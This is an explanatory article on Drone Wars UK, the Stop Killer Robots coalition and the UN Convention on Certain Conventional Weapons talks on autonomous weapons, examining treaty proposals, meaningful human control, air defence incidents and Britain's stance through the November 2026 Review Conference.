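# Drone Wars UK, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

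## The organisation, the campaign and the weapons convention

Drone Wars UK is a small British organisation that researches and campaigns against armed drones and the military use of artificial intelligence. It also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", alongside Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The coalition does much of its lobbying at the United Nations in Geneva, where states have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. The coalition urged states to act at the convention's Review Conference of November 2026. These conferences are held about every five years, and states can agree at them to start negotiations.

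### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on and given it a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. It attacks when its sensors detect a match. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

Suppose a military unit launches a small aircraft with an explosive charge, which circles above a road and dives at anything with the heat and outline of a tank. The crew chose the road and the target profile but not the particular vehicle that the aircraft hits an hour later, and they may not know what it was. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense, however far away its crew sits, because the crew watches a video feed, picks the target and fires.

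Campaigners want all weapons to be under meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand the weapon, oversee its use and foresee its effects in the situation at hand. A commander who has just seen tanks on an empty desert road would have a good case for meeting this standard if they limited the aircraft's flight to ten minutes over that stretch and could call it back. The same aircraft would probably not meet the standard if it flew over a town for a whole day, because lorries and farm machinery might match its target profile and the commander could not know who would be on the road by evening.

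States still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapons system, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Drone Wars UK researcher Peter Burt told Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)* that his organisation follows the approach of Article 36, a British NGO that works to reduce the harm weapons do.

### Drone Wars UK

Chris Cole founded Drone Wars UK. In a tenth-anniversary post, Drone Wars UK (2020) dated its start, as both a blog and an organisation, to 1 June 2010. Pat Gaffney, a member of its steering committee, writes in *Celebrating ten years of Drone Wars UK* that Cole had taken up the issue of drones the year before, as director of the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian peace organisation. He had also been co-ordinator of the Campaign Against Arms Trade, according to TruePublica's *Chris Cole* (2016). Woods and Slater (2011), writing for the Bureau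 of Investigative Journalism, credited the blog with uncovering details of the first civilian deaths caused by British drones.

The organisation has stayed small. Drone Wars UK's *The Drone Wars Team* lists three staff. Cole, the full-time director, writes many of the reports and gives evidence to parliamentary committees. Burt, who ran the Nuclear Information Service for six years, works three days a week on artificial intelligence and autonomy. Eleanor Taylor works three days a week on communications and research. A steering committee drawn largely from peace groups and universities meets three times a year. Drone Wars UK says the committee has seven members but names eight.

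The funding on record is also modest, and does not show the organisation's full budget. Cole (2012), in *Drone Wars Briefing*, acknowledged support from the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker foundation. The Edith M Ellis Charitable Trust's *Grants made* lists £4,500 for Drone Wars in February 2025. Drone Wars UK's public appeal that year, *Help Stop The Drone Wars Now!* (2025), had a target of £5,000, and its page showed £1,856 raised. Cole (2022), in *Drone Wars UK Annual Appeal*, told supporters that charitable trusts backed the research and that the campaigning depended more on individual donations.

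Most of the research starts from official records. Drone Wars UK files requests under the Freedom of Information Act, appeals when the Ministry of Defence (MoD) refuses, and has taken the ministry to court. One long dispute ended only after the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, threatened the MoD with legal proceedings. As Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* recounts, the ministry then handed over a list of 32 drone programmes it had funded. Only seven had produced drones now in service, and the ministry had blacked out the names of five others. Parliament and the press would otherwise lack this information, though the ministry still controls how much it releases.

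Drone Wars UK publishes the findings in a public dataset on British drone use and in reports, some of them joint with other groups. For example, *Back from the Battlefield* (Jones, 2014), written for Drone Wars UK and the civil liberties group Statewatch, examined police and border drones. Drone Wars UK's first long study of autonomy, *Off the Leash* (2018), covered British development of autonomous military systems. Staff also brief MPs, speak at local meetings and organise protests at RAF Waddington, a base from which crews fly armed drones.

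Beyond its work on autonomous weapons, Drone Wars UK seeks an international ban on the use of armed drones. It concedes that a ban is some distance away and meanwhile presses for limits such as an end to targeted killing outside war zones. It argues mainly that governments will strike sooner and more often if they can do so without risking their own forces, and that the danger shifts from soldiers to civilians. Drone Wars UK's *Our Mission, Role and Strategic Aims* also lists greater secrecy and weaker accountability among the harms.

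Critics have told Drone Wars UK for years that it focuses on the wrong thing. Some argue that a missile from a drone does the same damage as one from a crewed jet, so campaigners should oppose the policy of targeted killing rather than the aircraft. Others have urged it to work on killer robots instead. In its anniversary post, the organisation agreed that all these critics had a point, but it kept its focus on drones because studying one technology closely lets it test the claim that they make war precise and humane. That is a sound reason for the research but a weaker answer to the first objection, because evidence of civilian deaths from drone strikes supports a ban only if other aircraft would have killed fewer people or would not have been sent.

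Drone Wars UK began working on autonomous weapons through its work on drones. It sees armed drones as the "gateway" to autonomous weapons because much of the research into autonomy goes into combat drones, swarms and the automatic analysis of drone footage.

### Stop Killer Robots

Representatives of seven NGOs set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using such weapons. Human Rights Watch co-ordinated the campaign until 2021. At the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that several of the organisations involved had helped to win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They followed the same model in the new campaign, forming a broad coalition with a simple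 demand and a treaty as its goal. The campaign now seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *About Us*).

A steering committee of member NGOs, not the wider membership, governs the coalition. It sets strategy and policy and oversees membership, small grants and staffing. At the launch, the coalition opened membership to NGOs, community groups and professional associations that backed the call for a ban and would campaign for it. By the end of 2025 it had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, a tenth more than a year earlier.

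Stop Killer Robots says in its annual report that it completed its incorporation as a Swiss association, with a secretariat in Geneva, in 2025. According to the accounts in the same report, the association was legally established in 2023, lay dormant through 2024 and began operating in August 2025. Until then Mines Action Canada, a member organisation, had managed the campaign's money and staff. The association's first accounts show donations and grants of about 1.2 million Swiss francs, which puts it on a different financial scale from a group appealing for £5,000.

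### What "founder member" means

In *Drone Wars and 'Killer Robots'*, Drone Wars UK calls itself a founder member of both the international coalition and its British branch, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Burt repeated the claim to Parliament.

In its strict sense, the phrase does not fit Drone Wars UK's role in the international coalition. All seven NGOs behind the New York meeting sat on the first steering committee. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named that committee's nine members at the launch, and Drone Wars UK was not among them, so it cannot have been one of the seven. It is also not among the eleven members in the campaign's *Steering Committee members* (2018), the nine in the 2025 annual report or the twelve on the coalition's website. Those lists do not cover every year, but Drone Wars UK does not claim ever to have held a seat.

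Drone Wars UK is on record as supporting the campaign from its first public day, 23 April 2013. That day eleven organisations wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, asking Britain to work for a treaty, and Cole signed for Drone Wars UK. In the letter, sent on the notepaper of Article 36 (2013), the signatories declared that they "support the aims" of the campaign, which an organisation can do without joining it.

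Other lists from those years leave out Drone Wars UK, but such lists are poor evidence because they can be incomplete. When CCW states agreed in November 2013 to hold talks, nine British members of the campaign, including War on Want and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, welcomed the news in Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots*. Five British members wrote to the foreign secretary in April 2015, in a letter reproduced in Article 36's *UK should be at the forefront of international discussions* (2015). Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* uses the word "including" to introduce its list of organisations behind the Cameron letter, and names ten of the eleven, omitting Drone Wars UK, which had signed.

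It is unclear whether Drone Wars UK is currently a member of Stop Killer Robots. One text copy of the coalition's list of ordinary members, from a time when it counted "more than 250" members, has five entries under the United Kingdom, and Drone Wars UK is not among them. But the copy is incomplete, since it also omits Article 36, which has a seat on the steering committee.

The claim about the British campaign has firmer support. In December 2021 Cole and four others signed *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) on behalf of the campaign's steering committee. The others came from the United Nations Association – UK, Amnesty International UK, Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Drone Wars UK was therefore part of the British campaign's leadership by 2021, though the letter does not show when it joined the leadership. The claim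 that it was a "founder member" of the international campaign is best read as meaning that it was an early supporter.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW is a framework convention. Its main text covers general matters such as how states join and how they add new rules, while the rules on weapons sit in five separate protocols:

- Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect.
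- Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps.
- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind.
- Protocol V deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

A state that joins the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) must accept at least two of its protocols and is bound only by those it accepts. Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far* gives the number of parties to the convention as 128. A binding CCW agreement on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

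Article 8 of the convention allows any party to propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference to consider it. In practice states have usually worked through their regular meetings, as they did with Protocol V. In 2001 a Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a working body open to all member states, to study unexploded munitions. A year later the parties gave the group a mandate to negotiate, and they adopted the protocol in November 2003. Governments then had to accept it individually, and it took effect in November 2006, six months after the twentieth had done so.

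The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons first met in 2017 and had not received a mandate to negotiate a treaty by the end of 2025. For 2024 and 2025, the convention's parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Diplomats could therefore draft passages that read like a treaty while their governments remained free to say they had never agreed to negotiate one. The group's chair revised the resulting draft, known as the "rolling text", from session to session.

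States make decisions by consensus, which means a proposal passes without a vote if no member state objects. A government can let through a proposal it dislikes by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it. The practice applies to mandates and reports as well as to the final text of a protocol, so an opponent has several chances to object. In 2021 the GGE held three sessions and, as Digital Watch records, could not agree even on how to reflect its own discussions. Its report went forward with a summary by the chair attached.

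Defenders of the consensus rule argue that limits on weapons matter most when the states that own the weapons accept them, and that those states would leave a forum where others could outvote them. But the rule also lets one unwilling state delay all the others without losing anything itself. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans faced this problem and negotiated their treaties outside the CCW, without several of the largest military powers.

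NGOs can attend formal meetings, speak (usually after the states), circulate papers and hold side events for delegates between sessions, but they cannot table a formal proposal or block a consensus. Their access also depends on the meeting staying formal. When the official time ran out at the annual meeting of November 2022, and again at the GGE session of May 2023, delegates continued informally and Russia insisted that civil society leave. According to Stop Killer Robots, many states opposed the removal in May, but the campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross had to leave.

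## The treaty Drone Wars UK wants

Drone Wars UK set out its proposal most fully in April 2023, when Burt gave written evidence to a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence in weapons. He asked for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Many states accept this "two-tier" structure, but according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, they still disagree about which weapons to ban and which to restrict.

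### The definition, the bans and the duties

Burt's definition, which follows Article 36's, covers any technology that applies armed force based on a computer's processing of sensor data. Article 36's adviser, Elizabeth Minor, told the same committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)* that a target profile only approximates what people have in mind, so it will always include some objects that nobody meant to hit.

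This definition does not require artificial intelligence. One witness told the Lords in oral evidence that a definition of this kind covers air defences on warships and even mines. The treaty's scope would therefore be very wide, but it would not necessarily ban every weapon within that scope.

The treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot effectively control. Burt counts a weapon as uncontrollable if nobody can explain how it works, if it can set its own goals, or if it operates too fast and in too complex a way for meaningful control. He also includes any weapon whose target profiles can change without human approval or come from machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. States, manufacturers and commanders would have a duty to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and within the laws of war. Burt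 also wants the treaty to make it a war crime to use a weapon that is not under human control.

Later texts keep the main demands but word them more loosely. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) again called for both meaningful human control and a ban on systems that target people. The group's campaign page *Killer Robots Are Coming Unless We Act Now!* calls for a treaty that "rejects the automation of killing" and does not mention machine learning in target profiles. *The Strategic Defence Review and Drone Warfare*, also by Drone Wars UK, calls for talks to control "lethal fully autonomous weapon systems". Taken literally, that phrase would leave out much of what Burt wanted to regulate. Minor had advised against the word "lethal" because death is a possible result of using any weapon, not a feature of some. These are short campaign texts, and the differences look more like loose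 wording than a change of policy.

### Three weapons under the proposal

The treaty would ban a sentry gun on a border fence that fires at anything with the heat and outline of a human being, however well it worked. The ban would apply even if the gun covered only fifty metres of fenced and signposted ground for a single night, so that a commander could foresee its effects quite well. Burt objects that the gun hands a decision to kill to a machine that cannot be held accountable, and so reduces people to objects. Minor makes the same objection and adds that target profiles could encode race or sex.

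Better sensors would not answer that objection. But someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths may wonder why the treaty would ban this gun and allow a less accurate weapon that attacks vehicles. The ban depends on what the target profile describes, even though destroying a tank also kills its crew.

Burt would ban the small aircraft that circles above a road looking for tanks if its engineers had trained the software on thousands of pictures of tanks instead of specifying a size and a temperature. The crew would know what the aircraft should hit, but not which features of an image would trigger an attack, so they could not be sure what else might trigger one.

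That is stricter than his own standard of control seems to require. If the commander has just seen that the desert road holds only tanks, and limits the flight to ten minutes, they can foresee the effects without knowing how the software recognises a tank. Minor was more cautious. She proposed a ban on systems that people cannot adequately understand, but only asked the government whether it would find machine-learned profiles acceptable. In favour of Burt's version, roads seldom stay empty and a flat rule is easier to police. However, thorough testing can show how often trained software errs, and rules written by hand also fail, as the Patriot missile system's did in 2003.

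Profiles that change after launch are harder to justify, because the weapon in use is no longer the one the army tested. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepts that "learning systems" could evolve and that the ministry would have to adapt its legal reviews. It says a fresh review is appropriate when an update materially changes a weapon.

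Software that only advises falls outside the definition. According to Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians*, the British Army's prototype targeting network, ASGARD, identifies and ranks targets and suggests weapons to destroy them. The head of the army said ASGARD had cut this process from hours or days to seconds or minutes. If a person still decides on each strike, ASGARD is not an autonomous weapon, even if its software learned to recognise targets from examples. Burt worries that this safeguard is easy to remove. He told the Lords that an upgrade could remove the need for human approval in weapons already in use in Ukraine and the Middle East.

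Automated air defence is the most awkward case for the proposal. Burt would regulate these systems rather than ban them, but some of them meet his own test for a ban. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without further orders once the crew have put it in automatic mode. Burt would ban weapons that work too fast for meaningful control, and he told the Lords that speed and complexity had made human control of air defences "increasingly meaningless".

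He could avoid this by regulating a weapon's operating mode rather than the weapon itself, so that a crew had to approve every shot. But many short-range systems react in about six seconds, and a crew that stopped to deliberate might lose the ship. The Ministry of Defence instead holds that fast air defences may warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a city would.

### The 2021 study of air defences

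Burt's claims about air defence come from *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study that Drone Wars UK published with the University of Southern Denmark. The study challenges a view that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots itself expressed in 2020, that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control. They worked within tight limits, targeted munitions rather than people, and let an operator override them.

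Bode and Watts, two international relations academics, began with a catalogue of 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. It contains eleven short-range systems, eleven that protect a wider area and six that intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded what it does by itself, how upgrades had changed it and, where they could, how fast it reacts and how many targets it can handle at once. They relied on public sources such as manufacturers' brochures, which may be exaggerated, and they usually could not tell what orders crews had for using the systems. They describe the entries as indicative.

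They then examined five cases in which air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. They concluded that automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors who have little to do until something goes wrong, and then have only seconds to understand it. Burt summarised the causes as the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on their operators. Some of the five incidents support that account better than others.

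The two Patriot incidents fit best, because a machine made the mistake and people were in no position to catch it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, using criteria based on missiles found worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the US Army had trained them to trust the system. The army had also been so confident in the automatic mode that it had cut training, and the officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old who had just finished that training.

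The other three incidents turned more on human decisions, or on facts that nobody has established:

- **Iran Air 655.** The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down this airliner in July 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and took it for a fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft, and the captain did not know. His crew told him that the airliner was descending when their displays showed it climbing. (Bode and Watts contradict themselves on this, writing later that the display showed a descent.) But the captain chose the target, about four minutes after it appeared on radar. The Pentagon found that Aegis had "performed as designed", and a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and held its fire.
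- **Malaysia Airlines MH17.** A Buk missile killed 298 people over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The launch vehicle was apparently working without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it, so its crew probably could not tell a civilian aircraft from a military one. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the level of human control is uncertain.
- **Ukraine International Airlines PS752.** An Iranian Tor-M1 battery killed 176 people near Tehran in January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops. The operator tried to get authorisation, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts take this as a sign that the battery was in manual mode, because the software would not have classified an airliner that way.

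PS752 is good evidence that ten seconds is too short for a sound decision, but weak evidence against automation, since by Bode and Watts's reasoning the software would not have made this mistake. A person apparently selected the target in the PS752 and *Vincennes* cases, so neither fits Burt's definition of an autonomous weapon. MH17 would fit only if the Buk was in automatic mode. Bode and Watts would answer that blaming "human error" hides how the equipment shapes what operators see and how long they have to decide. That is fair for the *Vincennes*, where the change of track number could have misled anyone. It explains less about MH17, where the crew lacked equipment that other Buk crews have.

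Bode and Watts picked notorious failures and did not compare them with successful interceptions, so they can show how control breaks down but not how often. There is a rough figure for the Patriot, two of whose eleven engagements in the 2003 invasion hit friendly aircraft.

The study is more persuasive on how to write a treaty. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system fires, but it has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for years, says little more than a "warm body" at the controls satisfies it. A treaty that demanded human control without defining it could fail in the same way. Bode and Watts therefore want the law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's output.

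Such rules can make a weapon less effective. After the 2003 incidents, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from air force controllers before firing. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to wait for permission.

### Whether existing law is enough

International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Burt gives two reasons why this law is not enough. Autonomous weapons will create situations that the drafters of the existing rules never imagined, and governments interpret unclear rules to suit themselves, as he says the United States and Israel did when they sought acceptance for targeted killing by drone. A treaty would settle grey areas before states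 could exploit them. He also wanted new British laws, including an AI act with no military exemption, and an independent regulator with power over the armed forces.

The point about bending the rules only partly supports a treaty, since a government that reinterprets old law can reinterpret new law or refuse to join. Minor makes the more precise argument that existing law does not specify how large an area a single attack may cover or how long it may last. That mattered less when a person chose each target. With a weapon that can search a district for a day, a commander has to judge the risk to civilians in advance, for places and times the commander cannot picture. A treaty could limit area and duration so that the legal judgement stayed close to the facts. Article 36 (2015) had made the related point in Geneva that governments checking new weapons for legality have no common standard to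 apply while the law does not specify how much human control it requires.

The government rejected all this in February 2024. The Lords committee had recommended that it adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence replied that the conduct that worried the committee was "already prohibited under existing legal mechanisms". It feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, which it called a "threat to UK Defence interests" at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also argued that a definition based on what a weapon could do might cover systems that the armed forces never allow to act autonomously, and that adversaries would use legal pressure to hold Britain back while they developed unsafe weapons themselves.

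The ministry's two main claims are hard to reconcile. If the law already forbids everything a treaty would forbid, the treaty would place no new limits on Britain. It can threaten defence interests only if it would also ban weapons that the ministry considers lawful and may want. Burt's proposal would ban some such weapons, most clearly those that use machine-learned target profiles, so the ministry's fear is a reasonable description of what campaigners want. But the disagreement is then about which weapons Britain should give up, and existing law does not settle that.

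The case for refusing to adopt a definition is weaker still. In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored a paper in Geneva that defined autonomous weapon systems in almost exactly the words that the Lords later proposed for "fully" autonomous ones. The ministry could say that a working definition in a diplomatic paper does not bind national policy, but the lack of an official one is convenient. The UK Government told the UN in 2024 that it has no fully autonomous weapons, "meaning weapons that operate without context appropriate human involvement". Under that wording, no weapon is fully autonomous as long as the government considers the human involvement appropriate. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records a speaker in the Lords also complaining that having no definition made such assurances possible.

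Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the reply a public relations document. It ridiculed the idea that adopting a definition would expose Britain to Russian attack, which is not quite what the ministry had argued. It made a better point about the ministry's record, that Britain had talked mainly to allies who already agreed with it, although an agreement would also need countries that did not. Another good point was that the ministry had promised to hold to account anyone who used military AI illegally or unsafely, while Britain supported Israel, which had reportedly used machine learning to pick targets in Gaza.

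None of this answers the worry that Britain would bind itself while Russia did not. Burt came closer in 2023, when he pointed out that little is known about Russian and Chinese doctrine on military AI and that the ministry simply assumed the worst. But caution is also reasonable when little is known. Minor argues more strongly that standards will develop anyway, and that without a treaty the countries that use the weapons, including the adversaries Britain fears, will set them through practice. A treaty could give other states a standard to hold those adversaries to, even if they didn't join. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

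### If no autonomous weapon is acceptable, why regulate any?

Burt told the Lords that no autonomous weapons system could ever be "safe, reliable, and accountable", and that letting a machine take a human life could never be ethically acceptable, but he then proposed to ban only some of these systems. The contradiction comes partly from his broad definition, which includes a ship's gun that shoots down an unmanned missile. Such a gun need not kill anyone, so he can allow it and still oppose letting machines take human lives.

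The anti-tank aircraft is a harder case because it kills the crew of any tank it hits, yet the treaty would permit a version with a simple, fixed target profile and tight limits on where and when it flies. Burt could argue that under those conditions the commander does the killing and the aircraft is only a tool. But a commander could place the same limits on the sentry gun, which Burt would ban regardless. The proposal makes more sense as a compromise between a moral objection to all killing by machine and a judgement about which weapons a treaty could realistically cover.

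### Are drones a gateway?

Drone Wars UK justifies working on both drones and killer robots by claiming that armed drones are a "gateway" to autonomous weapons. Article 36 also saw the technology heading that way. In 2015 it told CCW states that the sensors and automatic target recognition in armed drones pointed towards lethal autonomous weapons. But it treated the objections as separate, calling concerns about drone strikes, especially those about human rights, "clearly distinct" from concerns about autonomous weapons. A drone crew can carry out an unlawful killing with full human control, so a rule requiring human control would not prevent it.

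The gateway claim is plausible, since a drone that already carries cameras, software and a missile needs few new parts to attack by itself. But Drone Wars UK's own study describes an older route to autonomous weapons. Navies had guns that could find and fire on targets automatically by about 1980, long before armed drones were common, and engineers added to that autonomy one upgrade at a time. Even a treaty that met all of Burt's demands would leave today's remotely piloted armed drones legal, and Drone Wars UK would have to win its ban on those separately.

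## Drone Wars UK and the Geneva talks

Drone Wars UK has had almost no visible role of its own in the Geneva talks. It does not appear on any of nine lists of delegates from 2014 to 2019. These run from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Delegation of Campaign Members* (2014), for the first informal meeting, to the list in Wareham and Kantack's *Report on Activities* (2020), for the annual meeting of November 2019. The UN (2019) listed about sixty people under the campaign's name at that year's two GGE sessions, and neither Cole nor Burt was among them.

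Other British campaigners attended, including Article 36, which had people on all nine lists, and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which sent someone in 2019. Several members of the coalition sent only one person, so a small staff did not rule out attending. The lists give no reason for Drone Wars UK's absence, but a group of three people who work mainly on British records had good reason to leave the Geneva talks to others. It may have attended after 2019, but no statement, working paper or side event there in its own name has come to light for any year, nor has any presentation there of its 2021 study of air defences.

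The coalition made joint statements on behalf of its members. Human Rights Watch (2017) recorded that it made a general statement at the GGE's first session before individual member organisations spoke. Sometimes a member delivered the joint statement. *Machines should not decide on life and death* (PAX, 2025) reports that Roos Boer of the Dutch peace organisation PAX did so in September 2025. The coalition also held side events, including four at the first informal meeting. *Inflection Point at the CCW* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) announced one for March 2026 with a panel of Austrian, Pakistani and Brazilian diplomats. Drone Wars UK supports this lobbying, and its website calls for a treaty "in conjunction with" the coalition, but there is no evidence that it helped to write the statements or plan the events.

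### From informal meetings to the failed conference of 2021

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Ninety of the convention's 125 parties attended the second, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and none said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Some wanted a pre-emptive ban, while others wanted only to keep a ban under consideration. The Review Conference of December 2016 then set up the GGE, which made the subject a formal part of the convention's work but did not commit the parties to writing new law.

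By March 2019 the coalition was losing patience. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, complained in Human Rights Watch's *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2019) that a small group of states had again limited the majority's ambition. The GGE met for only seven days that year. In November the parties gave it more time and asked it for "consensus recommendations" on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that could cover a treaty, a declaration or a guide to existing law. Russia and the United States opposed both a binding instrument and a political declaration, arguing that existing law was sufficient.

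In December 2021 the next Review Conference had to decide what to do with this work. Human Rights Watch (2021) said states could either adopt a mandate to negotiate a protocol or negotiate outside the CCW. The conference failed to reach agreement, and states did not start negotiations elsewhere. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* singled out Russian and American opposition.

Supporters of a treaty then secured the 2023 mandate in Geneva for the GGE to draft elements of an instrument. They also took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can pass a resolution over any state's objection. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reported that 166 countries voted for the Assembly's second resolution on these weapons, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. The resolution created a separate forum for discussion, which met in New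 York in May 2025.

### The rolling text

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a first rolling text in 2024 and revised it repeatedly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists three new versions of the passage describing the weapons within four days that August. Stop Killer Robots (2024) said of that session that there was "little to show for it". In June 2025 its director, Nicole van Rooijen, was more positive, telling UN Geneva (2025) that the text was "quite promising" and could become a basis for negotiations, though states were nowhere near starting them.

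The draft resembled Drone Wars UK's proposal in outline, with the same two tiers and human control at the centre. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36, which recognised the need for human control and judgement. The paragraph's requirements included oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person could assess whether an attack complied with the law.

But the draft did not ban weapons that target people. The coalition had pressed for such a ban throughout, including in Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), which argued that no machine can recognise a human being as having rights. The draft could allow a sentry gun on a fenced border if its commander kept enough control over it and its use complied with the laws of war, whereas Burt would ban the gun outright.

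The two also differed on how well people must understand a weapon. An earlier version required states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. That line had been removed by January 2026, when Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asked the chair to restore it. The requirement was close to Burt's demand for a ban on weapons that nobody can explain, and to Bode and Watts's demand that operators understand how a system picks targets. A chain of command alone meets neither demand. The Patriot crews of 2003 had one but did not know enough about the software to question it.

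A smaller dispute concerned the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which introduced the section on testing weapons and preventing harm. The phrase implied that the measures in that section were not themselves legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the GGE in March to delete it, as Human Rights Watch had in January. Both pointed out that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already legally requires many states to review new weapons.

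In September 2025, Brazil led a statement by 42 states declaring the draft ready for formal negotiations. France, Germany and twelve other NATO members joined it. Two months later a General Assembly committee called on the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

The GGE held its last session under the mandate a year after the 42 states' declaration. On the session's final day, Human Rights Watch asked states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and warned that anything less would undo twelve years of progress. The GGE instead adopted a report that Løvold (2026) calls "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Human Rights Watch still found some positive elements in the report, but was more encouraged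 by the number of states that now wanted to negotiate.

### Britain's part

Britain has taken part in the talks throughout, but has opposed new law or avoided committing to it. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, written during the early talks, said Britain was apparently the only state that had explicitly ruled out new law. Six of the ten British delegates on the UN's 2019 list came from the Ministry of Defence, including its research laboratory. The ministry, which Drone Wars UK monitors, therefore had a large part in presenting Britain's case.

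In 2023 Britain put forward draft articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Their full title, as Article 36 (2023) cites it, refers to prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". The draft went further than stating that existing law was enough, because it gave other states a text to discuss. But a prohibition on that basis mainly covers weapons that could not lawfully be used anyway. It would not ban a weapon simply because it targets people, or because its software learned to recognise targets from examples.

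In October 2024 Lord Browne of Ladyton asked the government whether it supported a treaty. UK Defence Journal's *UK committed to global discussion on autonomous weapons* reported that the defence minister, Lord Coaker, replied by pointing to the GGE. Britain had often called the CCW its preferred forum, but it did not join the 42 states that wanted to start negotiations there. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* emphasised that inconsistency.

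The wording of the draft makes Britain's absence harder to explain. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a paper by the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A year earlier, Britain had told the UN that it has no weapons without "context appropriate human involvement". The government could accept such language as policy and still refuse to be bound by it, which would be consistent with its worry about a treaty's effect on British defence. But France had moved further than Britain. In October 2019 the campaign had named both countries among eight states that opposed negotiating new law.

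Britain's stance at the Review Conference of November 2026 is unclear. Løvold's account of the conference names Russia and the United States as the states that weakened the text and does not mention Britain. This omission is weak evidence that Britain was not a leading objector, but it does not suggest that Britain backed a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, and that about a dozen states supported a shorter deadline of one year. Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that the convention's credibility depended on the decision.

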